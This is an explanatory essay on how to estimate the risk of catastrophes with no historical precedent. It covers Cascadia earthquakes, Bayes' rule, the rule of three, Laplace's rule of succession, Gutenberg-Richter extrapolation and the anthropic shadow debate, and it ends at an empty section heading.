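# Reasoning about catastrophes that have no precedent in the historical record

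## What it means for a catastrophe to have no precedent

Some catastrophes are missing from the records people use to judge how likely a disaster is. In the early 1980s, nobody had a record of a great earthquake (magnitude 8 or more) on the Pacific coast between northern California and Vancouver Island, and experts disagreed about why. Some thought the offshore fault could not produce one, while others thought the written record, about 150 years long, was too short to contain one.

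Seismologists, engineers who choose sites for nuclear plants and researchers who study artificial intelligence all estimate the risk of events with few or no past cases. Because they can't rely on counting cases, they also use an understanding of how the event would come about, comparison with similar places, physical traces, old testimony, expert judgement, and near misses, in which some of the causes of a catastrophe were present but the catastrophe did not happen. How much this evidence should change their estimates depends partly on why the record is empty.

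The fault off the Pacific coast lies in the Cascadia subduction zone, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. According to the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Cascadia Subduction Zone Megathrust*, the Juan de Fuca plate moves toward North America at about 4 centimetres a year, along a boundary about 1,000 kilometres long. At shallow depths, friction locks the two plates together, and strain builds in the rock until the fault between them slips in a great earthquake, called a megathrust earthquake. Only this type of fault can produce an earthquake above magnitude 8.5. According to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*, the magnitude scale is logarithmic, so each extra unit means a wave ten times as large on a seismograph and about 32 times as much energy. A magnitude 9 earthquake therefore releases about a thousand times the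 energy of a magnitude 7.

In 1984 the seismologists Thomas Heaton and Hiroo Kanamori considered three explanations for the seismic quiet in Cascadia, in a paper that Shearer reprinted in *Minutes of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (1988). The plates might have stopped converging, though the magnetic pattern of the sea floor suggested otherwise. They might be creeping past each other without earthquakes. Or they might be locked, with great earthquakes still to come. One team surveying the ground took a slow rise of the coast as a sign of creep, while another found that the land near Seattle was being squeezed, as it would be above a locked fault. The geologist Ray Weldon told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that a creeping fault should produce tiny earthquakes, but Cascadia's had none. In April 1987 Heaton was still asking a federal advisory council whether large earthquakes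 had never happened there or "we have not waited long enough".

### Three kinds of missing precedent

The usable historical record is the written and instrumental data that analysts use to estimate how often an event occurs. A hidden precedent is an event that happened in the place in question but is missing from that record. Scientists found one in Cascadia when drowned trees and Japanese documents led them to a megathrust earthquake on 26 January 1700, with a magnitude between 8.7 and 9.2. The first European expedition to explore the Washington coast arrived in 1775, too late to record the earthquake.

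People had nevertheless noticed the event. *The Orphan Tsunami of 1700* (2015), by Atwater, Musumi-Rokkaku and colleagues, recounts how samurai, merchants and peasants in Japan wrote about a flood from the sea that followed no local earthquake. Indigenous peoples in Cascadia had oral histories of great earthquakes and, according to Hakai Magazine's *The Great Quake and the Great Drowning*, knew about them well before geologists did. Only the analysts who estimated the hazard were unaware of the earthquake, because they used neither source.

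Other events have a partial precedent, having happened only elsewhere or on a smaller scale. Earthquakes sometimes start deep inside the sinking plate beneath Puget Sound. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Earthquake Probabilities and Hazards in the U.S. Pacific Northwest* (2025) lists damaging ones in 1949, 1965 and 2001, none above magnitude 6.8. In 2017 an earthquake of the same type reached magnitude 8.2 off Chiapas, in Mexico. Nobody has recorded one that large in the Pacific Northwest, and deep earthquakes leave so little mark in the soil that geologists cannot easily look for older ones. The Survey nonetheless warns that future ones there could be larger than the three on record, but the strength of that warning depends on how similar the two places are.

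Finally, an event may never have happened anywhere. One example is AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or lasting loss of human control caused by AI systems. Archives and sediments contain no instance of it, so any evidence about it has to be indirect.

Analysts do not always know at first which kind of gap they face. In 1985 Heaton and Parke Snavely wrote that there was no direct geological or historical evidence of great earthquakes in Cascadia. The zone could have had a hidden precedent preserved in the mud, or only the partial precedent of great earthquakes in places such as Chile. Fieldwork could settle that question for Cascadia, but it cannot for a technology that is still new.

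### Hard cases

Written history records no large asteroid impact, but geologists have found the crater at Chicxulub, in Mexico, where an asteroid struck 66 million years ago and, most of them think, ended the age of the dinosaurs. A large impact therefore has a precedent as a physical event, but not as a blow to an industrial society, because no such society existed then. Craters help scientists estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth, though they are little help in judging whether farming and trade would survive an impact.

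Nuclear war between major powers is harder to classify because older wars might count as partial precedents. Major powers have fought each other many times, and the United States dropped two nuclear weapons on Japan in 1945, but there has never been a war in which both sides used them, since such a war could not have gone unnoticed. One could project the pre-1945 rate of great-power wars forward, but fear of retaliation may have made leaders more cautious since then, in which case that rate is too high. The death tolls of those wars are probably too low to indicate how many people a nuclear war would kill.

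An engineered pandemic would have a new cause but familiar effects. Plague, smallpox and influenza have shown how fast a disease can travel and how many people it can kill, but their history is almost no guide to how often someone will build a pathogen and release it, on purpose or by accident. There may even be a small, unrecognized precedent, because an outbreak that began in a laboratory could pass for a natural one.

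### How the description and the length of the record matter

Whether any of these events counts as unprecedented depends on how it is described. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* counts 11 catastrophes since 1500, or about 2% a year, if a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. With a threshold of 10%, the rate falls to 0.2% a year, or about one event in five centuries. With a threshold of 100%, the count is zero. All 11 events were epidemics, wars or famines, so limiting the definition to catastrophes caused by a machine reduces the count to zero at all three thresholds.

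The number of precedents at Cascadia also depends on how the event is described. Geologists have evidence of at least 19 great earthquakes there in about 10,000 years. They are less sure how many of these broke the whole fault at once, at about magnitude 9, and how many were a series of magnitude 8 earthquakes close together. The difference matters less to a coastal town than it might seem, because the U.S. Geological Survey expects any given site to have a great earthquake about every 500 years either way.

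Any event can be classed as unprecedented or not, depending on how narrowly it is described. A sensible description includes only the features that affect how the event comes about. For earthquakes caused by a sinking plate, the plate's age and temperature may well matter, but the name of the nearest state does not.

The length of the record also matters, and it is not always exact. Heaton and Snavely thought it certain that no great earthquake had struck Cascadia since the 1850s, when settlers came in large numbers, and highly probable that none had since the 1790s. The University of Washington's *Geologists review history of huge Cascadia earthquakes* (1999) compares about 200 years of written history with seven great earthquakes in southwestern Washington in the past 3,500 years. The recurrence interval, or average time between events of a given kind, is therefore roughly 500 years. A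 150-year record covers less than a third of that interval, though it would be ample for the deep earthquakes under Puget Sound, which have come every few decades.

### Frequencies, reference classes and credences

Frequency evidence is a count of past events of the kind in question over a known period. Even a very small count can yield a number that looks reliable. Deep earthquakes struck the Puget Sound region in 1949, 1965 and 2001, at intervals of 16 and 36 years. From the average of just those two intervals, 26 years, the U.S. Geological Survey calculates an 85% chance of another within 50 years, though it cautions that the average may not be representative.

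Frequency evidence also requires a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the rate for a new one. The right choice is rarely obvious. *Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a man whose chance of living to 80 depends on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or male non-smokers, and no single frequency is the right one. In 1984, the rate for Cascadia was zero if taken from the zone's own written history, but much higher if taken from the world's other subduction zones, provided they were similar enough to count.

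Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that there is no reference class for existential risk from AI. A car insurer can start with drivers in the same city and narrow the set by age or type of car, but an analyst of AI risk has no comparable set to start from. Freitas Groff (2023) tried to build reference classes by collecting events that an AI takeover might resemble, and warned readers not to treat the results as the final word. The two sides disagree about how closely past events must resemble an AI takeover before the rate at which they occurred is informative.

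Some theorists would refuse to give a probability in such a case. Richard von Mises, who defined probability as a frequency in an endless series of trials, held that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person. On his view, a one-off catastrophe has no probability either. The usual alternative is to speak of a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. In Bruno de Finetti's account, which is based on betting, your credence in an event is 0.2 if you think 20 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar when the event occurs. You can have a credence in an event that has never happened before. Lynn Sykes, who chaired the 1987 council meeting, was evenly split on whether Cascadia slipped in earthquakes or by creep, which is a credence of about one half in each. Sykes also thought the chance of a magnitude 9 earthquake was remote.

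Two informed people can hold very different credences, which is a weakness of using them. Bayes' rule at least constrains how each person should revise their credences given new evidence.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The credence someone holds before a given piece of evidence arrives is the prior. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a credence of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets it out, one multiplies:

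new odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

An imaginary geologist in 1984 thinks there is a 20% chance that the Cascadia plates are locked and an 80% chance that they are creeping. She then learns that the land near Seattle is shortening by about 0.13 millimetres per kilometre each year, roughly in the direction of plate motion. She judges this shortening six times as probable if the plates are locked as it would be if they were creeping. Her odds that they are locked therefore rise from 1:4 to 6:4, or from 20% to 60%. The measurement is real, and Shearer reprints it, but the sixfold ratio is invented.

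A colleague could accept the measurement but dispute the ratio. At the 1987 meeting, James Dieterich noted that the shortening might be permanent deformation of the rock, which no earthquake would release. A colleague who took that possibility seriously might set the ratio at 1.5 and, from the same prior, end at about 27%. Writing out the calculation shows that the two disagree only about how a locked fault and a creeping one would each affect the land, and a better model of the rock could resolve that.

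*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that another year without a world-ending event doesn't favor a model in which all is fine over one in which disaster is coming, because it fits both equally well (a likelihood ratio of 1). That holds only when both models make a quiet year about equally probable. A model that gave disaster a 50% chance every year would lose most of its credence within a few quiet years.

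### Hazards nobody has named

A hazard with an empty record is different from an "unknown unknown", which is a hazard nobody has thought of. The geologists who argued over Cascadia had a named hazard and rival accounts of it, so they could work out what each account predicted. When nobody has thought of a hazard, there is no hypothesis to put into Bayes' rule, and nobody knows what traces to look for.

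The same hazard can move from one category to the other. According to Hakai Magazine, geologists first recognised in 1970 that a subduction zone ran between the Juan de Fuca and North American plates. Until then they had no reason to ask about megathrust earthquakes there. The discovery gave them a mechanism and a place to look, even though the written record still contained no account of such an earthquake.

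One can still make some allowance for what nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a report estimates the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. A correction of that size would barely change an estimate of 10%. This method is attractive because it doesn't require identifying the flaw, but it does require estimating the chance of disaster if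 the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that this is generally even harder to estimate than the chance of the flaw itself.

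## What an empty record shows

An empty record is evidence against an event only if the event, assuming it does happen from time to time, would probably have happened while people were keeping the record. We can estimate that probability for Cascadia, and it is low enough that 200 quiet years were weak evidence of safety.

### The chance of silence

Suppose an event happens r times a year on average, that this rate never changes, and that one occurrence makes the next neither more nor less likely. Divide a record of T years into n short, equal stretches. Each stretch has a chance of about rT/n of containing an event, so the chance that all of them are empty is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the stretches get shorter, that expression approaches a simple limit:

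P(no events in T years) = exp(−rT)

The product rT is the expected number of events in the record. If the record is as long as the average interval between events, rT is 1 and the chance of an empty record is still 37%. A record three times as long lowers that chance to 5%.

If Cascadia has a great earthquake every 500 years on average, the expected number in a 200-year written record is 0.4, and the probability that the record is empty is exp(−0.4), or 0.67. A geologist might start with even odds that great earthquakes happen there at that rate or never happen. An empty record is certain if they never happen, so the likelihood ratio is 0.67. Her credence that they happen falls from 0.50 to 0.67/1.67, or 0.40.

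That result depends heavily on the interval she has in mind:

| Average interval, if great earthquakes happen | Chance of 200 silent years | Credence that they happen, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 years | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 500 years | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 years | 0.96 | 0.49 |

Two centuries without a rupture almost rule out a rupture every 50 years, but they are hardly evidence against one every 5,000 years. In 1984 nobody knew how often the Cascadia fault ruptured, because the 500-year figure came from later fieldwork.

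### The rule of three

One can also work backwards and ask which rates would make the silence surprising. Setting the chance of silence at 5% gives exp(−rT) = 0.05. Taking logarithms, rT = 2.996, so:

95% upper bound on r ≈ 3/T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Like the exponential formula, it assumes a constant rate and independent events. For n separate trials, it gives an upper limit of 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can exclude a complication rate above about 3%.

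For Cascadia, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5% a year. The written record was therefore compatible with any rate from zero to one great earthquake every 67 years. The upper figure is more than seven times the rate geologists now estimate.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, an empty record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that claim needs a prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the prior can matter. In its example, radiologists know that an old contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. But if the radiologists had expected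 the two agents to be about equally risky, and had been 95% sure that the new one's risk was below 0.75%, then after the same 167 patients they should be 95% sure that it is below 0.11%.

Choosing a prior meant to express ignorance does not solve the problem, because statisticians use several such priors, which give different results. Winkler and colleagues found that after ten trials without an event, these priors gave upper limits on its probability ranging from almost zero to 24%.

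Using the upper bound is not always cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. This is too optimistic, because assuming a high false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of disease. An estimate that also drew on what medical experts knew about the test gave a 5.3% chance.

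### Laplace's rule of succession

People often want a single probability for next year instead of a bound. Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a formula for this in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2), or 1/(n + 2) if it has never happened.

To derive the zero-event case, let p be the unknown chance of the event in each trial, and treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. The chance of n quiet trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Weighting each value of p by that chance and taking the average gives:

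∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The rule assumes that p is the same in every trial and that, given p, the trials are independent. It also assumes the flat prior, which is usually the hardest part to defend. For Cascadia, 200 quiet years give 1/202, or about 0.5% a year, two and a half times the rate in the geological record.

Before any data arrive, the flat prior gives the event a 50% chance of happening in the first trial. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* points out that the rule would therefore have made nuclear war as likely as not in 1950, just after a second country acquired the weapons. It proposes using 1/(n + M + 2) instead, where n is the number of years without the event and M is chosen to give a sensible starting probability, perhaps from how often the two strongest powers have gone to war. After 73 years without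 nuclear war, an M of 50 lowers the yearly chance from 1 in 75 to 1 in 125. Someone still has to choose M, because the years without nuclear war don't determine it.

The rule also gives different answers depending on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Her assistant treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, about 52%. They disagree because they unknowingly started from different priors: before seeing any data, she gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2 and he gave it 1/11. Sevilla and Erdil suggest a formula that doesn't depend on the unit of time. After T years without an event:

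P(no events in the next t years) = 1/(1 + t/T)

If a record of T years contains no event, the formula t/(T + t) estimates the chance of at least one in the next t years. For great earthquakes in Cascadia, with T = 200 and t = 50, that chance is 20%. The formula does poorly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait, as was the case in Cascadia.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2024) explains that Laplace's rule, with its flat prior, also gives zero probability to the hypothesis that the event never happens, however long the record stays empty. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative that gives this hypothesis a positive probability. But doing so while keeping the flat prior for everything else can make "never" too probable. Suppose half the credence goes to "great earthquakes never happen in Cascadia"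 and the other half is spread evenly over all yearly chances from 0 to 1. After 200 quiet years, the credence that they happen drops to 1/202, about 0.5%, compared with 40% in the earlier calculation. It drops so far because the flat prior puts 99% of its weight on yearly chances above 1%, and nobody who had looked at other subduction zones would have expected great earthquakes that often.

### The same fault with a longer record

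*Turbidite Event History* (Goldfinger, Nelson and colleagues, 2012) uses layers of seafloor sediment to extend the Cascadia earthquake record to about 10,000 years. It identifies 19 or 20 earthquakes that broke all or nearly all of the fault. An empty record would have been overwhelming evidence that the fault does not break that often, because a fault that breaks every 500 years on average has only about two chances in a billion of going 10,000 years without breaking.

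If the rate is constant and the count is right, 19 events in 10,000 years put the yearly rate between about 0.11% and 0.30%, with 95% confidence. The written record alone was consistent with any rate from zero to 1.5%. A rate of 0.2% a year implies about a 10% chance of a great earthquake in the next 50 years, half the estimate from the formula based on the empty record. Goldfinger and colleagues put the chance at 7 to 12% for a rupture of all or most of the fault, and the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network cites a federal estimate of 10 to 15% for a magnitude 9 earthquake that ruptures the whole fault.

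Geologists dispute the exact count, but it makes little difference to what can be concluded from the written record. Toward the southern end of the fault, where smaller ruptures bring the average interval down to about 240 years, there would still have been a 43% chance of 200 years without a rupture. Someone who started at even odds would have lowered their credence that great earthquakes happen there to 0.30.

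### "It has never happened, so it is very unlikely"

In 2013 a participant in a Canadian broadcast called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute", since nobody had ever reported a failure at the site. An opponent replied that the risk might be very small but could never be zero. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, took the exchange as their starting point. Stated in full, the argument for safety has these steps:

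1. The record contains no event of this kind.
2. The record is long compared with the average interval between such events, if they happen at all.
3. If one had happened, somebody would have entered it in the record.
4. The rate during the period of the record is also the rate from now on.
5. So the event is very unlikely in the near future.

People who make the argument usually state only the first step and the last.

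Cascadia's written record was too short, but nobody could check this directly in 1984 because the interval between earthquakes was itself in dispute. An alternative is to set a threshold for "very unlikely" and use the rule of three in reverse to calculate how long a record is needed. Showing from silence alone that an event has a yearly chance below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 years without one. Müller and Landgrebe (2012), in *The link between great earthquakes and the subduction of oceanic fracture zones*, note that earthquake catalogues cover about 100 years, while some subduction zones have cycles of 1,000 years or more. A fault with a 1,000-year interval would leave a 100-year catalogue empty about nine times out of ten.

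An analyst can lengthen the record by pooling data from similar sites. Watching a hundred similar dams for 50 years gives 5,000 dam-years, and if none failed, the 95% upper bound on each dam's annual probability of failure would be 0.06%. The more the dams differ in their risk of failure, the less reliable this bound is for any one of them.

If only a fraction d of events reach the record, the chance of an empty record over time T is exp(−drT), where r is the event rate, and the 95% upper bound on the rate rises to 3/(dT). When half of all events go unrecorded, the bound doubles. When none would be recorded, as with a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive to record it, the record is empty whatever the rate and provides no evidence. Starting the Cascadia record in 1500 instead of the 1790s therefore wouldn't strengthen the case against great earthquakes there. It would add almost three centuries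 in which the usable record is blank, even though a great earthquake occurred in 1700. In the pipeline case, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on whether operators would have noticed and reported a small leak.

Strain builds up on a locked fault between earthquakes, which is a physical reason to expect the chance of a rupture to change with time. *Refining Time-Dependent Probabilities of Full-Margin Rupture Along the Cascadia Subduction Zone* (Milliner, Oskin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest Cascadia earthquakes depart from a constant-rate process. How they depart from it affects what a quiet period means. If great earthquakes came exactly every 500 years, a 200-year record starting at a random point in the cycle would be silent with probability 0.60, slightly less than the 0.67 for a constant rate. But Goldfinger and colleagues found signs of clusters of two to five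 earthquakes with unusually long gaps between them. Clustering makes long silences more common, so a long silence is weaker evidence.

For Cascadia, these corrections are fairly small. Milliner and colleagues found that the choice of statistical model for the intervals between earthquakes had little effect on the hazard, while the choice among three published chronologies of past earthquakes changed the 50-year probability by up to 6 or 7 percentage points.

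The assumption fails much more badly when people are changing the hazard. Years before the event was possible shouldn't count at all, so the absence of nuclear war in the Middle Ages is no evidence about its likelihood now. Even later years without an event are weak evidence about harsher conditions if they passed under mild ones. When the rate varies, the chance of seeing no events depends on the sum of the rates in all the past years. If a hazard doubles every year, that sum is roughly next year's rate, so the rule of three can exclude only a rate above three events next year. A century without an event gives essentially the same limit as a decade. Few hazards grow that fast for that long, but when a technology is changing quickly, as AI is, a count of years without a catastrophe can be close to useless.

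Sometimes every step of the inference holds, and an empty record is strong evidence. Deep earthquakes under Puget Sound have occurred about every 26 years on average. Suppose a neighbouring region had 200 years of good records with no deep earthquakes, and any that occurred would have visibly damaged its buildings. If deep earthquakes happened there at the same rate, the chance of such an empty record would be about 1 in 2,000, so a geologist who started with even odds that they did should almost rule it out. She would still have learned almost nothing about a type of earthquake that occurs every few thousand years.

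### From many small events to a few large ones

An empty record of large events often sits beside a full record of small ones. Seismologists use the Gutenberg-Richter law to get from one to the other. If N is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude M or more, then:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here a reflects how active the region is, and b, usually close to 1, is how steeply the number of earthquakes falls as magnitude rises. With b = 1, each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. A region with ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or more should have one of magnitude 8 or more every 100 years, and one of magnitude 9 or more every 1,000. So counting smaller earthquakes for a few years seems to let us estimate the rate of an event that nobody there has seen.

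Some subduction zones have no recorded earthquake above magnitude 8.5. Stein and Okal argue in *Spatial Distribution of the largest megathrust earthquakes* that some of the apparent differences between zones may come only from short records. The Gutenberg-Richter law predicts that earthquakes above magnitude 8 are about three times as common as those above 8.5, so a record long enough to contain one above 8 may easily contain none above 8.5. Many researchers had instead looked for something in the plates that prevented the larger earthquakes.

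Over a long extrapolation, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the predicted rate. If b in the imaginary region were 0.8 instead of 1, the magnitude 9 earthquake would come about every 160 years instead of every 1,000. The line must also bend or stop somewhere, and small earthquakes alone can't show where. At b = 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, but each releases about 32 times the energy, so the larger earthquakes account for more of the total energy than the smaller ones. Extending the line without limit would therefore require infinite energy, but the plates supply a finite amount.

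Large earthquakes can be either rarer or more common on real faults than the law predicts. Stein and Okal note that, worldwide, the largest earthquakes are rarer. But a locked fault can go without earthquakes of any size and then break all at once. Cascadia's main fault has had almost no small earthquakes in modern times, so extrapolating from them would have predicted almost no great ones, but it has had about 19.

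The process also has to stay the same over the period of the forecast. In southern Chile, major earthquakes struck about every 130 years over four centuries, ending with the giant one of 1960. If all of them had been as large as the last, the fault would have slipped faster than the plates were moving. Stein and Okal suggested that either the earthquakes had been unusually frequent in those centuries or the earlier ones had been smaller. Geological work then showed that the earthquakes of 1737 and 1837 were smaller, while the one of 1575 was comparable to 1960, so counting all the major earthquakes would have given the wrong rate for giant ones.

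Asteroids are a better case for extrapolation. Small ones hit the atmosphere often enough for us to count them, and large ones are much rarer. If the number above a given diameter falls with the square of the diameter, an object ten times as wide is a hundred times as rare. The same gravity governs large and small objects, and the rate of impacts changes slowly compared with a human lifetime. Astronomers can also check the estimate for large asteroids by counting them through telescopes and by counting craters on the Moon, so they don't have to rely on extrapolation alone.

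Human catastrophes lack that kind of check. In the count of catastrophes since 1500, raising the threshold from 1% of the world's population killed to 10% cut the rate tenfold, to 0.2% a year. Extending the pattern one more step gives human extinction a rate of 0.02% a year, or once in 5,000 years. Very little evidence supports this estimate. The rate at the 10% threshold rests on a single event, and the epidemics, wars and famines in the count may have no way of killing everyone. For example, a disease stops spreading when it runs out of people to infect, and a weapon that could reach every survivor would kill through a different process from the one that caused the earlier deaths.

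## Catastrophes that would have left no one to record them

Anyone who knows that people are alive already knows that no past catastrophe killed everyone, so the absence of one from the historical record adds no information. Researchers disagree about whether the fact that people are alive is itself evidence that such catastrophes are rare. If it is, humanity's long survival can be used to put a limit on the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and hazards nobody has thought of.

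### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people underestimate the risk of events severe enough to have prevented their own existence. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe, because they would have left no observers. The argument has four steps:

1. Scientists estimate how often hazards such as impacts and eruptions occur largely by counting their traces on Earth.
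2. An event above a certain severity would have wiped out humans or their ancestors, or left the planet unfit for observers to evolve by now.
3. Anyone who counts the traces therefore lives on a planet that has had no such event in its recent past.
4. That planet's history is likely to contain too few severe events, so the true rate is higher than the count suggests.

Their toy model has a single supervolcanic eruption, which happens in some stretch of the past with probability P. If it happens, humans survive it with probability Q. Given that humans exist today, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the eruption happened:

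P(eruption | humans exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues set P, the probability of an eruption, at 0.5 and Q, the probability that people survive one, at 0.1. Out of 2,000 planets like Earth, 1,000 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 100 of those. Adding the 1,000 planets without an eruption gives 1,100 planets with people on them, and only 1 in 11 of these has an eruption in its past. The true probability of an eruption is 5.5 times this observed frequency. The ratio between the two grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that past frequencies are no guide to the risk of an event that nobody could survive.

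The model first appeared in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007), which traced the bias to an asymmetry between past and future. A catastrophe large enough to leave no observers could happen in the future, but nobody could find traces of one in their own past.

The 2010 paper gives the ages of impact craters as a possible example. Very large craters are missing from the recent past, with Chicxulub the one clear exception. But the same gap would appear if large impacts were simply rare, so the craters can't show that the bias exists.

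The bias should matter most where Earth's history is the main source of data. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a passing black hole from data on nearby stars, whose history did not depend on human survival. The Moon's craters are an imperfect check on estimates of asteroid impacts, because scientists cannot date many of them precisely and most of the large ones come from a bombardment about 4 billion years ago.

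### Earth's long survival

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, apply similar reasoning to events that would sterilise a whole planet. They argue that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not show that such events are extremely rare, because observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however few planets survived. Their example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. They suggest that Earth might just have been very lucky even if vacuum decay typically sterilised each cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years.

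The formula for silence gives a planet facing that rate a probability of exp(−400,000) of lasting 4 billion years. The observable universe has far too few planets for even one to be likely to survive. The suggestion is therefore defensible only if the whole universe is immensely larger than the part we can observe, or if we adopt a rule that our own survival never counts as evidence.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided relying on Earth's survival by looking for evidence of catastrophes that people could have survived to see. For example, none of the solar system's other planets has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years. That method fails for vacuum decay, because nobody could see it destroy another planet before it reached Earth, so they used the date of Earth's formation instead. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would stay intact for long, and most observers would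 live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated that if sterilising events were less than 2.5 billion years apart on average, observers would have less than a 5% chance of finding themselves on a planet that formed so late.

Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that an asteroid or a supernova can sterilise a planet only after the planet has formed. If the rate of such events is constant, a planet that forms late has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years as one that forms early, so Earth's formation date is no evidence about these hazards. The objection applies less to vacuum decay, which could destroy a region before any planet formed there.

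### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction for the shadow is needed. In his Supervolcano case, an eruption occurs before each generation with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack belongs to the nth generation and knows Q. He learns from the rocks that eruptions came before a fraction f of the generations so far. Thomas argues that if n is large, Jack should be confident that P is close to f, just as he could estimate a coin's chance of landing heads from many flips.

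Sarah fishes a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Her catch is no evidence about how many smaller fish are in the pond. Jack likewise could not have found a fatal eruption in his past, so the example seems to support the shadow. But if Sarah knows that the net was designed to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. She therefore has to ask whether the size of the holes is connected with the size of the fish, as well as whether she could have had different evidence. Jack's position is like this second version, because life is much more likely to reach the nth generation if fatal eruptions are rare.

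In Barking Dog, Jacob flips a coin n times to estimate its chance of landing heads. Each time it lands heads, there is a known chance that his dog will bark, but she never barks. If she stays quiet after each head with probability q, and Jacob has counted k heads, the probability that she never barks is qᵏ, whatever the coin's bias. Once he knows the number of heads, her silence gives him no further information about the coin's bias. Heads represent eruptions, and barks represent fatal eruptions.

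Jacob would have existed even if the dog had barked, whereas a fatal eruption would have prevented Jack's existence. Thomas introduces Jill to show that this difference doesn't matter. She lives on Mars, faces no risk of extinction and studies Earth's history, so she could have discovered a fatal eruption there. But she and Jack have the same information about the eruptions, so they should arrive at the same estimate.

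An example shows how the effects combine. Suppose Q is 0.1 and Jack's people have lived through one eruption in 11 generations. Jack compares P = 1/11, the observed frequency, with P = 1/2.

| | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 generations | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 0.39 | 0.099 | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
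| Both | 0.0005 | 0.039 | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

Survival is strong evidence for the lower rate, 1/11. Given survival, though, the observed frequency looks like an underestimate, because survivors would expect to find about one eruption if the true chance were 1/2. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for survival and for the single eruption gives 72 to 1 in favour of 1/11, the same ratio Jacob would get from one head in 11 flips. The two effects differ in size, but they cancel in the sense that together they leave Jack with the ordinary estimate.

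Someone who already knows P can use the factor of 5.5 to work out how many eruptions to expect in a survivor's past, but Jack knows the number of eruptions and wants to find P. Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect, as when someone interprets a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

Toby Crisford had made much the same argument in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, with the example of an imaginary planet where catastrophes kill nobody but sometimes turn the blue sky green for good. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But once they have counted the catastrophes, the colour of the sky gives them no further information about the rate.

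### What the reply assumes about existence

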